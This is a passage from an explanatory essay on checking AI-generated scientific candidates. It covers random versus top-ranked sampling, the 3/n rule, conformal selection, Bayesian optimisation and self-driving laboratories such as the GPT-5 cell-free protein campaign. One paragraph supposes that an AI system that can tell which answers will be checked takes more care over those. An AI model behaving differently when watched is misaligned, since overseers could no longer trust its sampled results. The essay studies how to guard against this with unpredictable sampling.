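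In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the entries and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In many entries, very similar metals, such as terbium and samarium, occupy separate fixed positions in the crystal. At the temperatures where chemists make such compounds, these atoms almost always mix at random, so an entry that looks new may be a known structure with its atoms artificially sorted. About 11% of the entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

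They also drew ten entries at random from the full list and matched every one to a structure already in a database of known crystals. Cheetham later told Nature that they had found "quite a lot of things that were ridiculous".

Ten entries are a small sample, so up to 31% of the list, or about 119,000 entries, could still have structures with no known match, by the same calculation as for ten correct answers. Cheetham and Seshadri also considered the method promising, and were impressed that it had found a new composition for one complicated type of alloy.

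Errors in the list do little harm if chemists treat it as a set of suggestions, since a chemist can see that an actinium compound is impractical and skip it. The errors do more harm when someone counts the entries as known materials or trains another AI system on them. Neither use involves making the compounds, so the errors may never be discovered.

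## Testing only some of the candidates

Cheetham and Seshadri judged GNoME's list of crystals by drawing ten entries at random. Random sampling is the better way to learn how reliable a whole batch is, but a chemist who wants a useful new material would do better to start with the top-ranked candidates. An organisation that can test only some of its candidates has to decide how many tests to devote to each aim.

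### Top-ranked and random samples

Chemists searching for drugs that act on the dopamine D4 receptor, a protein in the brain, used docking to score 138 million molecules. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* reports that the search had a hit rate of 24%, and that the rate fell almost steadily as the docking scores got worse. From that decline, the researchers estimated that one molecule in 873 would bind the receptor reasonably strongly.

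The 24% is therefore a poor guide to the whole library. Applied to all 138 million molecules, it would mean 33 million active ones, whereas the estimate from the whole range of scores is about 158,000. The 24% also includes some weaker molecules, but they explain only a small part of the gap. A random sample would have represented the library better but would have been a poor way to find drugs. If one molecule in 873 is active, 500 random tests have only a 44% chance of finding any.

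Testing more of the top-ranked candidates doesn't remove the bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with people's ratings of AI responses. The researchers made rejected responses about twice as likely to be picked as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. If people reject 20% of all responses, such a sample will show a rejection rate of about 33%, and enlarging it only narrows the margin of error around that wrong number. The test results alone can't reveal the bias, because they contain no information about the untested candidates.

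A random sample has the opposite weakness, since it contains few of the top-ranked candidates that an organisation is most likely to use. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) analysed AI models that wrote many programs for each task and submitted the one with the highest score. For the smaller of two models, submitting the highest-scoring of 100 programs instead of a random one raised the average success rate from 54% to 72%. But on ten of the 164 tasks it lowered the success rate by more than one percentage point, and on one of them by 72 points, because the highest-scoring programs were worse than the average program.

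The highest-scoring of 100 candidates comes from the top 1% of scores about 63% of the time, but a random sample of 500 has only about five candidates from that range. Fitas proposes testing high-scoring candidates more often, with probabilities fixed in advance, and giving each of those results less weight to correct for the extra tests. For a search of up to 100 candidates, nearly a quarter of the tests would go to the top 1%.

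In simulations with 500 tests of the smaller model's programs, this design kept every estimated success rate within six percentage points of the true rate in 95% of runs, compared with 14 points for random testing. The same tests therefore showed both how good the average program was and how good the chosen one was likely to be. The method assumes that the AI system and the scoring don't change, and Fitas tried it only on existing collections of programs.

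### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose that a share p of a large batch is faulty and an organisation tests n candidates at random. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests find no faults, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the batch is faulty, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same claim takes about 460 tests. A single failure among the 300 would raise the 95% limit to about 1.6%.

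*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can only rule out a death rate above 5%.

The upper limit on the fault rate hardly depends on the size of the batch, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample. 300 tests that find no faults support the same 1% limit for 30,000 candidates as for 10 million, but a 1% fault rate among 10 million would mean 100,000 faulty candidates.

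The limit also applies only to faults that the test can detect. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If a test catches a share s of faults, the limit becomes 3/(sn). For a test that catches 80% of faults, as in the earlier coating example, the limit after 300 clean results is 1.25%.

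Each subgroup needs its own limit. If only 30 of the 300 tested molecules belong to an unusual chemical class, the limit for that class is 3/30, or 10%. The limit is the highest rate consistent with the results, not an estimate of the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators' guidance uses the 3/n rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. This can make those side effects look more common than they are.

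The table compares the limit with the chance of catching a fault that affects one candidate in 10,000, which is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Random tests, all clean | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Three hundred tests are enough to show that a batch is mostly sound, but they will miss the rare fault 97% of the time.

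### How many tests it takes to find a hit

Finding one good candidate usually takes far fewer tests. If a share h of candidates would pass, the chance that k tests find at least one hit is

1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

If about 27% of candidates are hits, as in Claude's protein-binder campaign, testing five gives a 79% chance of finding at least one, and testing ten gives a 96% chance. If only 5% are hits, testing five gives a 23% chance, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59 tests.

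A laboratory can run fewer tests by working in stages. At the 27% rate, it could test five designs and order another five only if all of them fail. It would use about six tests on average instead of ten, with the same 96% chance of a hit. However, about one search in five would need a second round, which would take another three weeks at the speed of the binder campaign.

These calculations assume that the laboratory knows the hit rate, but hit rates vary a lot between problems. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 of 35 small proteins designed to bind PD-L1, a target in cancer treatment, were hits. It also reports four hits among nine proteins of another type, designed for a different target. With only nine tests, the true hit rate for the second group could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

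An average hit rate can hide this variation. Suppose that designs for half of all targets have a hit rate of 54% and designs for the other half never work. The average is still 27%, but five tests per target find a hit for only 49% of targets, compared with 79% if every target had a 27% hit rate. Going from five tests to ten would barely help. Claude's campaign was somewhat like this, since its results varied so much between targets.

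The 3/n rule also shows when a laboratory has given up too early. According to *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), an earlier campaign tested 30 designs for binding GM2A, a human protein involved in a rare inherited disease, and none worked. Thirty failures rule out only a hit rate above about 10%. The researchers then used an AI agent to design new candidates, and nine of the 89 tested bound GM2A, which is also about 10%. The new method may well have been better, but the 30 failures were weak evidence that GM2A could not be bound.

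Small samples also make it hard to compare search methods. *CACHE Challenge #1* describes a contest entry that found two hits by docking, a hit rate of about 3.4%, and none among 24 molecules chosen by matching their chemical features to a template. The researchers calculated that even with the same hit rate as docking, the template method would have had about a 45% chance of finding no hits, so they drew no conclusion about which method was better.

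### Conformal selection

An organisation with thousands of untested candidates may want a shortlist that is mostly right, even if it misses many good ones. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, give a way to set the expected share of false candidates on the list, called the *false discovery rate*. The method, *conformal selection*, works with any scoring model. For a yes-or-no property, it has four steps:

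1. Train a model to score candidates. Set aside some tested candidates that the model never saw in training. These are the calibration set.
2. For each untested candidate, count the calibration candidates that failed the test but scored at least as high. Add one, then divide by one more than the size of the calibration set. The result is the candidate's p-value, which is small if very few known failures scored so well.
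3. Sort the untested candidates by p-value, smallest first.
4. Choose a target q for the false discovery rate. If there are m untested candidates, find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and shortlist the first k candidates.

Suppose a laboratory has 999 calibration candidates and 1,000 untested ones, and will accept a false discovery rate of 10%. Three calibration failures and 40 untested candidates scored above 0.9. Each of the 40 has a p-value of at most 4/1,000, which equals qk/m (0.1 × 40/1,000), so all 40 qualify. (The method would choose a longer list if one also met the condition.) About three in 1,000 tested candidates were failures with such high scores, so about three or four of the 1,000 untested ones should be too, or about 10% of the list of 40.

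Jin and Candès tried the method on 41,127 compounds that laboratories had already screened for activity against HIV. About 3% were active. They used some of the compounds for training and calibration, and treated the results for the remaining 8,000 or so as unknown. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Target for false candidates | Compounds shortlisted | Actual share false | Share of active compounds found |
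|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 64 | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 240 | 50% | 41% |

The method met its target each time, but with a strict target it missed 92% of the active compounds. Jin and Candès used a small, briefly trained neural network, and a better model would probably find more. When the next step is a cheap assay, a 50% target may be better, because the method then finds about five times as many active compounds as it does with the strict target.

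Jin and Candès also tried a simpler, standard method on the same data. It guarantees 90% accuracy across all compounds, and they selected the ones it predicted to be active. About 80% of the selected compounds were inactive. Even with guaranteed accuracy of 99%, more than 35% were inactive. As with the AI filter in the earlier base-rate example, high accuracy across all compounds did not ensure high accuracy among the few selected.

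The target applies to the average over many shortlists, so a particular list may be worse. An organisation may have a fixed number of tests to fill instead of a fixed target. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) adapts the method to this case by letting the user choose the length of the list after seeing the scores, and estimating what share of the list is false. Assay errors can also make calibration results wrong, a problem that *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) addresses.

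The most important assumption is that tested and untested candidates are alike. This holds if the laboratory chose the calibration set at random from the same library. It often fails with old records, because chemists mostly test compounds they expect to work. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculates how large the resulting error can be. If 20% of the tested candidates were failures but 80% of the new ones are, a shortlist with a 10% error target can be nearly 40% failures. Failures are four times as common in the new pool, so up to four times as many can reach the shortlist.

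*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) offers a correction that gives more weight to the tested candidates most like the new ones. It works if recorded features, such as a molecule's structure, explain how chemists chose what to test, but not if they relied on unrecorded hunches.

Choi proposes testing a random sample of the new pool first and using it for calibration. This restores the guarantee, but a small sample limits what the method can find. With a calibration set of 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so a shortlist from 1,000 candidates with a 10% target must either be empty or contain at least 100 candidates. If only 50 of the 1,000 are good, at least half of any list that long will be bad candidates, and the method will usually return nothing. With 999 calibration candidates, a shortlist can contain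 as few as ten. Random tests can therefore make later searches much more productive, even if they find few hits themselves.

### Choosing tests for the information they give

A laboratory can also use earlier results to choose each new test, rather than choosing the whole sample in advance. *Scaling Science* describes two established ways to do this. *Bayesian optimisation* looks for the best candidate, using a model that predicts how good each one is and how uncertain that prediction is. *Active learning* chooses the test that should reduce uncertainty the most.

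Uncertainty can make a candidate worth testing even when its average prediction is unimpressive. Suppose the best material so far scores 10. The model predicts with certainty that candidate A would score 11, and predicts that candidate B is equally likely to score 5 or 15. Testing A gains one point, while testing B has a 50% chance of gaining five, for an expected gain of 2.5. If B scores 5, the laboratory keeps its old material and has used up only the test.

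In active learning, a test is nearly useless if its result is almost certain. By the usual measure, a yes-or-no test gives one bit of information if both results are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if the chance of a pass is 1%. A test's implications for other candidates often matter more than how uncertain its own result is. One test that shows whether a family of molecules can enter a cell may be more useful than a dozen tests of individual members.

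*Scaling Science* proposes choosing the test method together with the candidate, instead of sending every candidate through the same sequence of cheap and then expensive tests. A cheap screen can waste money if it is inaccurate. Suppose that 10% of candidates are good and a reliable assay costs $100 per candidate. Finding a good one with the assay alone costs $1,000 on average. Adding a $10 screen before the assay cuts this to about $340 if the screen passes 80% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, but raises it to $1,020 if the screen passes only half of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones.

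If a laboratory records a poor score from a screening simulation as a failure, an AI system that uses the record may keep rejecting a candidate that nobody has tested. *Scaling Science* recommends keeping such scores out of the permanent record by default, unless they influenced a decision.

Bayesian optimisation and active learning are mature methods for problems with a clear goal, such as finding the temperature that gives the highest yield. *Scaling Science* proposes that language models take over the choice of tests across many fields, using general scientific knowledge to judge which are worthwhile. This proposal is speculative. AI judges agreed poorly with scientists in Bao and colleagues' study of hypotheses, and a model that misjudges a test's value will direct scarce laboratory time to the wrong experiments.

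Candidates chosen this way also aren't a random sample, so their pass rate doesn't show how reliable the whole batch is. A laboratory that wants to estimate that as well can reserve some tests, perhaps one in ten, for candidates drawn at random.

### Markets for laboratory time

When many organisations share laboratories, someone also has to decide whose candidates go first. Tomašev and colleagues want to rank hypotheses by how much a test would reveal, their value to society, their cost and their feasibility. Promising hypotheses would move from computer checks to small experiments and then to full-scale ones, so that nobody commits a large budget before the evidence supports it. Because no central committee could rank millions of hypotheses this way, Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which AI agents do much of the ranking.

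One proposal is for laboratories to use prices in a prediction market to decide what to test. A contract might pay $1 if a candidate passes a specified test, so a price of 30 cents would suggest that traders give the candidate about a 30% chance of passing. Markets with human traders have predicted which published experiments other researchers could reproduce, which is some evidence that this approach can work. AI agents could trade on far more questions than people have time for.

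Another proposal is to allocate laboratory resources by *combinatorial auction*, in which a team bids for a package, such as time on an instrument and the chemicals it needs, and gets all of it or none. If these were auctioned separately, a team might win the instrument time but not the chemicals, and the time would go to waste.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest holding back part of the income from a discovery until another laboratory has reproduced it. The system would assign that laboratory at random and hide whose result it was checking, to make collusion harder.

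They recognise that people could manipulate such markets, for example by creating thousands of AI agents to bid up their own hypothesis, so the proposal includes identity checks, deposits that cheats would lose, and monitoring for collusion. Markets also favour whoever can pay. A hypothesis about a disease found mainly in poor countries might never reach the front of the queue unless governments or charities promised to pay for a success, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend. Trading agents that run on similar models may also share the same errors, like the AI judges described earlier.

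A prediction market can settle a bet on a candidate only if somebody tests it. If laboratories test only the candidates with the highest prices, traders who wrongly dismissed a good candidate never lose money, so nothing corrects the market when it is too pessimistic. Testing a few low-priced candidates at random would help, because any trader could then be proved wrong.

These markets exist only as designs, and human forecasts about published experiments are only indirect evidence that AI agents could rank experiments that have not been run. Auctions for packages of laboratory time seem easier to introduce, because they need only bidders who know what their experiments require.

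### Where sampling fails

Random sampling is a poor defence against rare but severe harms. Suppose an organisation plans to act on 100,000 AI answers, ten of which would cause a disaster. A random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including any of the ten. If experts can pick out the 1,000 most dangerous-looking answers, and eight of the ten are among them, testing those would find all eight. Targeted testing like this works much better than random sampling, but only for harms that somebody has thought of. It also gives no estimate of how many harmful answers remain. If the possible loss is large enough, the organisation has to test every answer it acts on.

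Sampling also fails when the batch changes, because the hit rate in one batch may not hold in the next. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) reports three rounds of designing aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind a target, for the blood-clotting protein thrombin. None of the 167 designs in the first round worked, because they stuck to the extra sequences that the laboratory attaches for copying them. By the 3/n rule, the hit rate for such designs was at most about 1.8%. After the system learned from the results, 54 of 208 new designs worked in the second round (26%) and 131 of 311 in the third (42%).

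The first limit was correct for the first round but did not help predict the second. Results improved in this case, but they can worsen just as quickly when a developer updates a model or users start asking harder questions. An organisation can keep sampling each new batch, but it will then be able to conclude less about each one. If it spreads 300 tests evenly over ten batches, finding no failures in a batch's 30 tests limits that batch's failure rate only to about 10%.

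In the third case, an answerer's tested answers are better than its untested ones. This can happen without deception. An AI system may have trained mostly on questions that can be tested quickly, and so be better at those. A person or an AI system that can tell which answers will be checked may also take more care over them, as a restaurant might clean its kitchen before an announced inspection.

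Part of the remedy is to collect all the answers before drawing the sample, and to draw it by a method that the answerer can't predict. The tested and untested answers in that batch will then differ only by chance. But the sample can include only questions that somebody is able to test. Three hundred correct predictions about which proteins bind would be little evidence that the same system can predict which drugs are safe to take for 20 years. A random draw is also little protection against an answerer that is wrong on only one answer in 10,000, if that answer is the one that matters most.

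## How self-driving laboratories work and how much faster they test

Sampling leaves most candidates untested. Laboratories can test more of them by using robots, and a self-driving laboratory also uses software to choose what to test next. In the 2000s, a team led by Ross King built an early example, a "robot scientist" called Adam that studied yeast genes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, selected experiments that would tell them apart, ran the experiments with robots and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis.

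Suppose a gene is equally likely to do job A or job B. A yeast strain without the gene has a 90% chance of growing if the job is A, but only a 20% chance if it is B. If the strain grows, the probability of job A rises from 50% to 82%. If growth were equally likely either way, the probability would stay at 50%, however quickly the robots ran the experiment.

King's team later built Eve, a robot scientist for drug discovery. According to *Genesis* (2024), Eve's most significant finding was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including a drug-resistant form of the enzyme. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces today's self-driving laboratories directly to Eve.

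### One round of the loop

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, the repeated cycle of testing and adjusting. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston, run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to reduce the cost of making proteins in a cell-free mixture. Adaptyv made Claude's binders in this kind of mixture. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments over six months.

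In the first round, GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture using only its training. From the second round, it also used earlier results. Each plate had 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells. Software then checked that the robots could carry out the design, for example that the volumes were allowed and the ingredients were in stock. Some designs failed this check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as the laboratory needed.

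Ginkgo's scheduling software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots and coordinated the instruments. Each instrument stood on a cart with a robotic arm, and a track carried plates from cart to cart. Scheduling can affect the experiment. Reactions normally ran for 20 hours, but some ran for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.

The robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly each well glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. Software compared the glow with that of wells holding known amounts of the protein, calculated the yield in grams per litre and returned the results to GPT-5. GPT-5 interpreted them in notebook entries and designed the next round.

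### Bayesian optimisation

GPT-5 chose recipes by reasoning about chemistry and earlier results. In materials science, self-driving laboratories more often use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses recipes using a formula.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives a reaction its highest yield. Before any tests, the model predicts a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It also assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, with a correlation of 0.61 between yields at temperatures 20°C apart and 0.14 between those at temperatures 40°C apart. The laboratory measures a yield of 40% at 60°C and 60% at 100°C. From these two results, the model calculates a new prediction and uncertainty for every other temperature. This kind of model is called a *Gaussian process*.

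One common rule is to test the setting with the highest *expected improvement*. This is the average number of points by which the test would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If μ is the predicted yield, σ its standard deviation and b the best yield so far, then

expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The table gives the formula's results at four temperatures.

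| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 50.0% | 5.9 points | 0.1 points |
| 110°C | 59.7% | 4.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 120°C | 56.9% | 7.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 140°C | 51.6% | 9.9 points | 1.1 points |

The laboratory tests 120°C, although the predicted yield is higher at 110°C. The yield at 110°C is probably close to the 60% already measured at 100°C, so a large gain is less likely there.

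Suppose the test at 120°C gives a yield of 66%. The model raises its prediction for 110°C to 64.7%, but the standard deviation there falls to 1.7 points, and the expected improvement over the new best is only 0.2 points. At 140°C, the prediction rises to 59.2% and the expected improvement is 0.7 points, so the laboratory tests 140°C next.

Another common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each prediction and picks the highest total. A higher multiple makes the laboratory explore more. In the table, a multiple of one would select 120°C and a multiple of three 140°C.

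Bayesian optimisation searches only among the settings that people give it. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 ingredients that weren't on Ginkgo's list, and several of them were in the best recipes. It proposed some of the ingredients that made the best published method cheap before it had seen that method.

### Fewer experiments or more per day

High-throughput screening also uses robots, but they work through a list that people fixed in advance. In a closed loop, each result affects the choice of the next experiment, so the laboratory can reach a goal with fewer experiments. Automation lets a laboratory run more experiments per day. A laboratory can have either gain without the other.

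For example, suppose that each test takes a day and that a laboratory trying settings at random needs 120 tests to reach its goal.

| Method | Tests needed | Tests run at once | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, by hand | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Random choice, with robots | 120 | 12 | 10 |
| Closed loop, one test at a time | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Closed loop, in batches | 36 | 12 | 3 |

The robots alone make the search 12 times as fast, and the loop alone makes it six times as fast. Together they make it 40 times as fast, less than the product of 72, because the software chooses all the tests in a batch before seeing any of their results. The figure of 36 tests is an assumption, but any laboratory that works in batches is likely to lose some speed this way.

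GPT-5's batches were very large. It designed the 7,502 recipes of the first round without any experimental results to learn from, and over six months it could use one round's results to design the next only five times.

Reports of faster science often don't make clear whether a laboratory gets through experiments faster or needs fewer of them. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory for new materials in Berkeley, California, gets through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. For Ada, a laboratory that makes thin metal films, the hundredfold gain was in the number of experiments needed. In a simulation based on its data, 100 well-chosen experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones.

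A closed loop saves tests by leaving most possible settings untested, which is fine if the goal is to find one good recipe. It doesn't reduce the tests needed for a backlog in which every prediction must be checked. To find out whether each of the 453 predicted functions for *E. coli* proteins is right, biologists need at least 453 tests, and only higher throughput will get them done sooner.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

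Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much closed loops reduce the number of experiments. They use two measures. The *acceleration factor* compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the loop needs

The *enhancement factor* compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

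enhancement factor = best result from the loop / best result from the reference method

In the example above, the one-at-a-time loop has an acceleration factor of 120/20, or 6. If after 20 tests its best yield is 66% and random testing's best is 55%, the enhancement factor is 66/55, or 1.2.

The reference method is usually random choice, which improves predictably. After n random tests, the best result has an even chance of being in the top 1 − 0.5^(1/n) of all possible results. That is the top 3.4% after 20 tests and the top 0.6% after 120. A loop with an acceleration factor of 6 reaches the top 0.6% in 20 tests.

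Adesiji and colleagues found 33 published acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. The factor tended to be higher when a search had more adjustable settings, because random tests cover a large space thinly.

Enhancement factors also varied widely. The highest found was 23, in a search for catalysts, while two studies of how to 3D-print tough structures reached at most 1.2. Much of the difference comes from the problem rather than the software. If the best possible result is only 20% better than the median one, no method can achieve an enhancement factor above 1.2. The advantage over random testing was usually greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, or 40 to 80 for a search with four settings. After that, random testing slowly catches up.

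A median of 6 probably overstates what a competent laboratory would gain, since few scientists choose experiments at random. In a simulated search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed ten, an acceleration factor of about 1.3. In another study, 50 chemists and an optimiser searched the same records of a reaction with ten adjustable settings. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser was ahead by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them. People seem to do well at the start, when general knowledge of chemistry helps most, and worse once there are many results to combine.

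The evidence is also limited. Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors come from laboratories that physically ran both methods, and the rest come from replaying old data or from simulations. The seven have a higher median, 18, but two of them come from the same experiment, which gives a factor of 18 or 56 depending on the target. Adesiji and colleagues found that only 40% of 111 studies of self-driving laboratories reported any direct attempt at benchmarking. Laboratories whose software did badly may have been less likely to publish a comparison.

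### Three recent systems

GPT-5's best recipe made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published method's $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The loop accounts for only part of this improvement. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract that makes the protein. The team also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the $698 method. Results improved sharply in the next round, which Smith and colleagues attribute to all the changes together.

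At their prices, the published mixture cost $1,676 a litre, so the new yield alone would have brought the protein's cost down to about $551 a gram. Most of the further drop to $422 came from using less cell extract and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the published method's cost. GPT-5 did not choose these smaller amounts, because the robots added a fixed amount of each to every standard reaction, but its recipes had to keep the yield high with less of both.

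Nobody ran a second campaign with another way of choosing recipes, so there is no acceleration factor for GPT-5. The laboratory tested about 29,500 recipes in six months, or more than 1,100 a week. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. Another AI model scored the proposed plates in the first three rounds, but Smith and colleagues could not establish that higher-scoring designs were better.

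A model's existing knowledge can further reduce the number of experiments. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected Google's Co-Scientist to a partly automated furnace that grows thin films from hot gases. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think model adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes. Researchers then grew single layers of three semiconductors (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide), each on the first attempt.

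Sun (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, interviewed Haozhe Wang, who led the laboratory work at Duke University. Wang's students had expected to spend months on trial and error, because a published recipe often works only with the equipment it was written for. Wenbin Kang, an engineer at City University of Hong Kong, said that Bayesian optimisation finds good settings by running many experiments, whereas this model inferred them from knowledge of the process. Kang thinks efficiency could improve by orders of magnitude if the result holds up.

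Three successes in three attempts are encouraging but not much evidence. By the same calculation as for ten correct answers, the true success rate could be as low as 37%. The researchers needed many more attempts with a material new to the laboratory, one of a family of layered compounds called MXenes. The AI substituted a much safer powder for a toxic starting material that reacts violently with air, and generated more than 200 recipes. The team saw the first sign of the target material after about 25 experiments. Wang told Sun that the process isn't a fully closed loop, because people are still very important in it.

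Since the robot scientist Eve's malaria work, the Chalmers team has added language models and automated reasoning to it and used it to study yeast, as Wik (2026) describes in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. The team gave Eve the yeast's genome, earlier studies and existing knowledge of yeast metabolism. Eve then identified open questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and refined its hypotheses. King says that people are still needed to set research priorities, interpret the wider significance of results and provide ethical oversight. Wik does not report how many hypotheses or experiments were involved, so the announcement supports the claim that Eve can run the whole cycle but not any particular speed-up.

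### What automation leaves slow

GPT-5's six rounds took six months, although incubation would have taken only five days if all the plates in each round had incubated at the same time. Smith and colleagues don't fully account for the time, but staff had a lot to do between and during rounds. At first, four wells with the same recipe often gave very different yields, because some solutions formed solid particles or were hard for the robots to dispense accurately. Staff tested replacements by hand. They also bought the ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for and prepared the better cell extract. The first three rounds took about four months and the last three took two, even though the last round was the largest.

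Robots also break down. Sisson reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop work at the A-Lab at night, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras. A laboratory that jams after every 24 hours of work would run 75% of the time if it had to wait eight hours for someone to arrive, but 96% of the time if a student could clear each jam remotely in an hour. Some equipment wasn't designed for robots. In the A-Lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

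Cost limits which experiments can go into a loop. Smith and colleagues say that materials, not staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories. Their reactions were tiny, and each contained less than three cents' worth of ingredients at the final recipe's price. Testing 29,500 candidates is much harder to afford when each is a new protein that a company like Adaptyv has to make from scratch.

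A laboratory can save money by taking a cheap, low-resolution measurement of every sample and having a model use it to predict the result of an expensive one. The laboratory then takes the expensive measurement only when the prediction is uncertain. If the measurements cost $5 and $100, and the model is uncertain about 30% of the samples, the average cost per sample falls from $100 to $35. But the results for the other 70% are predictions, and the laboratory has to check some of them to know how far it can trust the model.

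Small, cheap tests can also be misleading. The recipe with the lowest cost per gram in 2-millilitre tubes yielded 3.04 grams per litre there, but only 0.29 in the tiny wells that the robots used for screening. Another recipe yielded more than the first in the wells (0.78) but less in the tubes (2.77). Smith and colleagues think differences in oxygen supply are the likely reason. Staff retested leading recipes by hand in the tubes, which is slower but closer to the published method's conditions.

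Self-driving laboratories help most in fields where tests are quick and cheap, instruments can measure the result as a number, and there are many settings to adjust. Kang expects thin films, two-dimensional materials and chip manufacturing processes to change first, because robots and instruments can take over most of the work. The benchmarks that Adesiji and colleagues collected are also mostly from materials science and chemistry, including catalysts, batteries, nanoparticles and solar cells. In their simulations, Bayesian optimisation had the largest advantage when good settings were rare and hard to find. Noisy measurements also affected those searches most, greatly increasing the number of experiments needed.

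Self-driving laboratories help much less when the biological experiments are slow. A loop that tested drugs on the aged motor neurons described earlier would get results only about twice a year, so the software would have to choose nearly all the drugs before seeing any results, much as in a screen planned in advance.

Even in a field that suits automation, a loop may finish long before scientists know what they have made. The MXene recipes took little time to generate, and about 25 experiments produced a promising signal. But Schmidgall and colleagues say they need further experiments to confirm the material's atomic structure, and Wang's team also has to test whether the material is stable and whether they can make it again.

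## When a robot-run experiment counts as verification

To verify a claim by experiment, someone has to carry out the procedure, infer the sample's properties from the readings, and decide whether that is enough to establish the claim. A machine can take over any of these steps, and each carries different risks.

In *automated execution*, robots mix, heat and measure the samples. In *automated interpretation*, software turns the readings into a statement about the sample, such as how much of a compound it contains. In *automated judgement*, a fixed rule or an AI system determines that this statement establishes the claim, for example that the laboratory has made a new material.

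In GPT-5's search for cheaper protein recipes, robots ran the experiments and software calculated the yields, but people retested the leading recipes by hand to help judge which was best.

### Which step weakens a check

Automated execution usually does the least damage, because most robot failures are easy to notice. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports an average error rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half at the A-Lab, the self-driving materials laboratory in Berkeley. It classifies 89% of these errors as mechanical, such as an arm failing to pick something up. The affected task stops until a person fixes the problem. A robot can also fail without anyone noticing, for example if a bottle contains the wrong powder, but a human chemist would make the same mistake.

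Automated interpretation is riskier. Software can misread an accurate measurement even though, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out, nature isn't trying to deceive the scientist as an opponent in business or war might. If the software shares a wrong assumption with the system that made the prediction, the experiment can seem to confirm a false prediction. This risk is small when the reading measures the claim almost directly, as when a fluorescent protein's glow shows how much of the protein there is, but much larger when several explanations fit the same reading.

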